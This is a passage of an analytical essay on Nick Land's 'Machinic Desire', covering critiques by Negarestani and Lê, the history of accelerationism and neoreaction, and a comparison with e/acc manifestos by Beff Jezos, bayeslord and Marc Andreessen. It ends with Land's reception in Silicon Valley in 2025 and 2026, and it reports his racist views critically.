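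Land could try to avoid this choice by appealing to Kant, who held that time belongs to how things appear to human beings, not to things as they are in themselves. The central sentence concerns what "appears to humanity" as history, so the order of before and after might be part of that appearance. But then "future" also applies only to appearances, and Land can no longer use it to say where the invader really comes from.

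### Negarestani's objection

Reza Negarestani objects mainly to how Land uses the idea that the future can act on the present. In his December 2025 polemic in Triple Ampersand, he grants that there is nothing disreputable about feedback, or even about the thought that the future in some sense informs the past. But he charges Land with treating time as an authority that nobody can question. On his account, Land treats anyone who objects to the course of capitalism as a symptom of the human security system, so "nothing has to be answered on the merits". "Teleoplexy" supports the charge. Land argues there that criticism of modernity begins from the interests of stability, and comments, "It is the prison, and not the prisoner, who speaks."

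Negarestani also argues that winning a competition doesn't justify the winner, and that survival doesn't show what a process was selecting for. A standard example in philosophy is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Every working heart does both, but selection favoured the pumping. Similarly, machine intelligence might accompany successful capitalism without being what capitalism is for.

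Vincent Lê defended Land in a 2019 article by appealing to the principle that "only time will tell". On this view, demonstration replaces discussion, and superior intelligences will eventually correct human ideas better than argument could. Negarestani replies that this appeal is itself a reason, given by someone who says reasons are obsolete. A defender can also use the principle to say, at any date, that it is still too early to judge.

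Negarestani adds that feedback ought to increase people's sense of responsibility, because their present choices already bind the future. The factory example supports him, since people who understand a loop of this kind can sometimes choose which of its futures comes about. If a government promised to top up the value of any new factory to 101, no firm could lose by building. Every firm would build, each factory would be worth 150, and the government would pay nothing.

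A defender's best reply is to separate Land's forecast from his treatment of critics. Explaining why someone objects does not refute the objection, and Land is wrong wherever he treats it as a refutation. But the forecast could still be true, and in "Teleoplexy" he accepts that it could prove false. He says that research has to follow the economy's development "whether to confirm or disconfirm" the singularity, and that even a negative result would be useful because it would yield an adequate ecological theory of the age of human influence on the planet.

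This is a good but limited answer to the charge of immunity. Land undercuts it at the end of the same essay by saying that only the finished hyperintelligence could fully understand the process. He also gives no measure or date for testing the forecast. A defender would have to supply both, for instance by saying that the forecast is false if automated firms improve their own methods ever more slowly for a set number of years.

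## From the essay to accelerationism and e/acc

On page 340 of *Fanged Noumena*, Land turns the words "still further" from *Anti-Oedipus* into an instruction for revolution to go still further with the movement of the market. Accelerationism is the later name for positions of this kind. "Machinic Desire" is one of its early texts, but calling it the origin would overstate its role.

In *Anti-Oedipus*, the words are part of a question. Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary and consider the economist Samir Amin's advice that poor countries withdraw from the world market. They then ask whether the answer might be to go in the opposite direction, since "perhaps" the flows are not yet deterritorialized enough. Land drops the question mark and the "perhaps". Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, a profile based on an interview from late 2025, attributes the firm answer to Deleuze and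 Guattari themselves, which makes Land look more faithful to them than he was. Land also narrows their idea. According to Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment*, he disagrees with them by insisting that there is no deterritorialization beyond the logic of capital.

Others had made similar arguments before 1993. In *Libidinal Economy* (1974), Lyotard claimed that industrial workers had enjoyed the destruction of their old way of life. When Land restated accelerationism in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he named as a forerunner an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it would hasten the revolution.

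The term "accelerationism" in its current sense comes from one of its critics, the British theorist Benjamin Noys, although Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967) already had a faction of Accelerationists. Noys tried the word out on his blog in 2008 and put it into print in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), so sources give both dates. The art journal e-flux reports that he was referring to *Anti-Oedipus*, *Libidinal Economy* and Jean Baudrillard's work of the mid-1970s. In Noys's account, these writers wanted to crash through what Marx had called the real barrier to capitalist production, capital itself, by turning capitalism against itself. Noys considered this an exotic form of the belief that things must get worse before they get better. Vincent Lê points out in *The No-Human Future* (2026), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, that Noys did not mention Land in the 2010 book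 and made the connection only in *Malign Velocities* (2014).

Land's "Meltdown" (1994) became better known than "Machinic Desire". It opens with an Earth captured by a "technocapital singularity", and d'Ancona begins his profile with its most famous line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". But Land had already written of a "planetary technocapital singularity" in "Machinic Desire", in a passage that Compact quotes. The 1993 essay can therefore reasonably be considered an early source of the vocabulary. It also combines a call for more markets with the idea that markets are producing an artificial intelligence.

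### Left accelerationism and neoreaction

In 2010, a closed workshop on accelerationism at Goldsmiths in London, timed for the coming publication of *Fanged Noumena*, revealed a split between left and right. Three years later, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for the left. They argued that capitalism now holds technology back, and that its infrastructure should serve shared goals under democratic planning. One of their models was Cybersyn, the telex network through which Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to coordinate nationalized industry. Williams also objects that Land confuses speed with acceleration.

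Williams and Srnicek thus kept the idea of acceleration but wanted to steer it, which Land had rejected. They largely dropped the word "accelerationism" in *Inventing the Future* (2015). According to a 2025 retrospective in e-flux, the movement did not last because it had mostly inverted the left's technophobia instead of engaging critically with technology.

Land, by contrast, took up the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, a software developer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012). The two became the best-known writers of neoreaction, an online movement against democracy and equality. Yarvin used the name "the Cathedral" for the universities, the press and the bureaucracy, which he thought governed in place of elected politicians. He proposed to replace democracy with states run as corporations, each under a chief executive answerable to shareholders.

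Compact presents this as less of a conversion than it seems. In the 1990s, Land held that the human security system was restraining capitalism, and in a 2013 blog post he gave the Cathedral that role. He had become less confident, however. In 1995 he told *The Guardian* that the signs pointed to "a really big upheaval" in 1996. The dot-com crash and Facebook came instead, and Facebook rewarded people for displaying the fixed personal identities that Land had expected networks to dissolve. After his forecast failed, he blamed the Cathedral for the delay.

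Land is openly anti-democratic and holds racist views. He endorses what he calls "race realism" and "human biodiversity", the latter a term d'Ancona describes as a euphemism for racial science. He rejects the ethical order that followed the Second World War because he believes ethnic groups differ in their average traits. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* recalls his prediction of a "hyper-racism" in which intelligent elites leave "genetic refuse" behind. The New Centre for Research & Practice, where he taught, ended its relationship with him in March 2017, citing tweets with "intolerant opinions about Muslims and immigrants". Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* (2025), quotes him as saying that he is "a demographic-reconstruction alarmist" because he likes liberalism.

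These views don't follow from the 1993 essay. Its replicants are orphans without ancestry, and in the same year Land described the worship of race as a mark of Nazism. But nothing in the essay rules these views out, because it gives no weight to persons and therefore none to their equality.

In his 2017 restatement of accelerationism, Land returns to the language of feedback. He calls deterritorialization "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about", and writes that "the process is the critique". By this he means that capitalism already does to the social order whatever a critic could ask for, which leaves revolutionaries with little to do. He also tells readers to expect to be too slow to think the matter through.

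### The e/acc documents

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI safety.

Jezos described the movement's origins in March 2023, in an online conversation with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z. In the transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalls that he and his friends met in Twitter's audio rooms to discuss the meaning of life and "started ripping on EAs and AI safety". The conversation also shows that Andreessen knew the movement's founders seven months before he published his own manifesto.

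Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted that July after an earlier text by a third author, Swarthy. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, according to which matter that receives energy from outside can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. They argue that living things replicate because more copies use more free energy, and that intelligence helps them find new sources of it. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources inside the larger organism of civilization. In their account, capitalism directs resources to the useful meta-organisms and is "hence a form of intelligence".

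The physics supports much less than this. A forest fire also dissipates energy quickly, but that doesn't show that the universe prefers fires to forests. A commenter on the post made the moral objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe". Jezos and bayeslord use that phrase for the tendency they want to follow. Even if the universe has such a tendency, people still need a reason to help it along, and Land's call for more markets also lacks such a reason.

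Their argument against regulation is better. It relies on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In their summary, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an industry is firms that multiply their output by 1.1 each year, and the other half is firms that multiply it by 0.9. The average factor is 1 and the variance is 0.01. After a year the faster firms have 55 per cent of the industry, so the average factor is 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9, or 1.01. With factors of 1.3 and 0.7, the variance is 0.09 and the average rises to 1.09. A rule that makes firms more alike would slow this improvement.

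Fitness in this calculation means only growth. If the faster firms grow because they sell something addictive or dump waste in a river, selection favours them just as strongly. The calculation also assumes that a failed experiment ruins only the firm that tried it. People who worry about advanced AI reject this assumption because they fear a failure that would harm everyone at once.

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) leaves out the thermodynamics and is written for a wider public. He describes an upward spiral in which competition lowers prices, buyers spend the savings on other things, and this demand leads to new products. He says technology and markets together make up "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine". The enemies he lists include central planning, the precautionary principle and talk of "existential risk".

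### What e/acc keeps and what it reverses

All three texts treat technology and markets as one process that feeds on its own output, and all three oppose attempts to control it from above, but they differ on nearly everything else.

| | Land, "Machinic Desire" | Jezos and bayeslord | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The process itself, which uses people as material | Civilization and consciousness, in any kind of body | Everyone who buys goods and services |
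| Who steers | Nobody | Nobody, but people can help | People, as "masters of technology" |
| Whether acceleration is a choice | It happens anyway, though Land calls for more | A natural tendency that people should speed up | A "conscious and deliberate" effort |
| What becomes of humans | Machines that copy themselves replace them | Intelligence moves to non-biological forms | They multiply, to 50 billion or more |

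Jezos and bayeslord are closer to Land than Andreessen is. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the sun goes round the earth. But they want consciousness to survive the move away from biology, and they reassure readers, without giving evidence, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in competition. Land offers no such reassurance in 1993. He treats thought as something matter does without a subject, so he has no reason to want one.

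Andreessen contradicts the essay most sharply on whether the machine benefits humans. "It serves us," he writes. In support, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create, leaving 98 per cent for everyone else. That is good evidence about past inventions, whose users were people with incomes. For the future, he relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He says this guarantees high employment at any level of technology.

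If a translator can do 20 pages a day and a machine does equally good work for 5 dollars a page, nobody will pay her more than 100 dollars a day. If the machine's price falls to 5 cents a page, she can earn at most 1 dollar a day. Changing jobs would help only if machines had not become as cheap in other jobs too. Comparative advantage can still hold, because some work may always be worth buying from her, but it doesn't set a minimum for her pay. Andreessen could answer that each dollar buys more when prices fall, but this would make up for her lost pay only if food and rent fell as fast as the price of translation.

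This stems from a disagreement about facts. Andreessen follows the economist Julian Simon in calling people "the ultimate resource", while Land expects machines to stop depending on people, as DNA may once have stopped depending on clay. If automated industry can one day repair and reproduce itself, the benefits Andreessen promises will depend on who owns and governs it, not just on market exchange.

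Andreessen is no more consistent about choice than Land was in 1993. He wants deliberate acceleration "to ensure the fulfillment" of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, but if people have to make the law hold, it is more like a policy. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined", which is hard to reconcile with Land's idea of an invasion from the future.

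### Borrowing and resemblance

The documents show two debts to Land. In a footnote to the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord write that Land also emphasized capitalism as a form of intelligence, in "his original founding text for accelerationism". They don't name the text. "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown" both fit the description well, and both contain their phrase "technocapital singularity". The second debt is Andreessen's, who credits Land for the techno-capital machine. He also lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, together with Jezos and bayeslord. The list has 56 entries, including the fictional John Galt, so it is weak evidence of how closely he read any of them.

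Other similarities to Land could have independent sources. Andreessen calls the market "a form of intelligence" just before he invokes Hayek's argument that no central planner can know what buyers and sellers know, and that argument is enough to explain the idea. Land's interest in Prigogine's dissipative structures resembles e/acc's interest in Jeremy England's work, but Jezos and bayeslord present theirs as physics. Like Land, they also like the idea of many small states competing for members and capital, but they credit it to the investor Balaji Srinivasan.

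Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), written from the accelerationist left, dismisses e/acc as "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". This description fits Andreessen, whose arguments mostly come from economists he names. It fits the *Notes* less well, because they welcome a successor to the human species, which market optimists do not usually do.

### Land's reception in 2025 and 2026

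Some people in Silicon Valley did not see Land as an optimist. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), published weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, calls him accelerationism's "sharpest thinker", treats him as a challenge to answer, and seeks a moral outlook that "doesn't abandon our own agency". In October 2025, Andreessen's firm, a16z, discussed Land on a podcast and described him as "Silicon Valley’s favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher".

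That month the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson's audience that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley" and had an occult purpose. Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how far his influence reached and was not in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He added that the influence ran the other way, saying "That stuff is coming back to us." He was applying the central claim of "Machinic Desire" to his own career. His documented influence needs no such explanation, because he published in the 1990s and his readers cited him about thirty years later.

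In February 2026 Land appeared at a private party in San Francisco, hosted by Wolf Tivy, the founder of *Palladium*. VICE's reporter was told that the house belonged to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney. The guests included the musician Grimes and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Worldcoin. Land spoke for about an hour on Calvinism, simulation theory and cosmic despair, and then met Yarvin for the first time. He said it would be "absolutely fantastic" to see the world break up into a patchwork of microstates, but that nobody expected it soon. The evening shows that some people who build AI are curious about Land, but not that his ideas affect what they build.

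Land's recent remarks on AI express both satisfaction and surprise. He told Compact that language models are a triumph for decentralized technology because developers train them instead of programming them. In "Meltdown" he had backed this approach, known as connectionism, over AI built from explicit rules, and he was right. But the decentralization exists only inside the network, since a few companies decide what to train and train it in enormous data centres. Politics has not gone as he forecast, and he admitted, "This isn’t the near future that I was seeing." He had told neoreactionaries to leave politics alone, but technology investors backed Donald Trump in 2024, and an allied faction now has influence in the White House.

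Lê thinks that Land's admirers in technology have misunderstood him. Lê's book *Unknown Lands* was launched in Melbourne in 2026, but Hurst (2026) reports in *Land Down Under* that Lê wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018, so his reading was not a response to e/acc. In the *Aeon* essay, Lê says that two popular kinds of accelerationist "have it wrong": white supremacists who hope terrorism will bring down society, and technologists who expect AI to improve everyone's life. On his reading, Land has wanted since the late 1980s to break people's habit of treating themselves as the centre of reality. Around 1988 Land hoped revolt against capitalism would do this, and by 1993 he hoped capitalism's own machines would.

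This reading of the essay is convincing, and it counts heavily against Andreessen's "It serves us". Land's own comments support it. He told Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". But he also said that people can cooperate with the process, though not command it. This is close to the view in the *Notes*, which profess faith in a process of adaptation that nobody controls.

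Land is also less strict than Lê about who counts as an accelerationist. He does not mention e/acc in his conversation with Lê, but he discusses communists who want to speed up capitalism because they expect it to abolish work. He disagrees with them about where it leads, but says that if they recommend acceleration, "then I’m your brother." He is hostile only to people who want to slow the process down, and he regards AI safety and anti-capitalism as nearly the same thing. By that test Andreessen is an ally, even though he has misread the essay.
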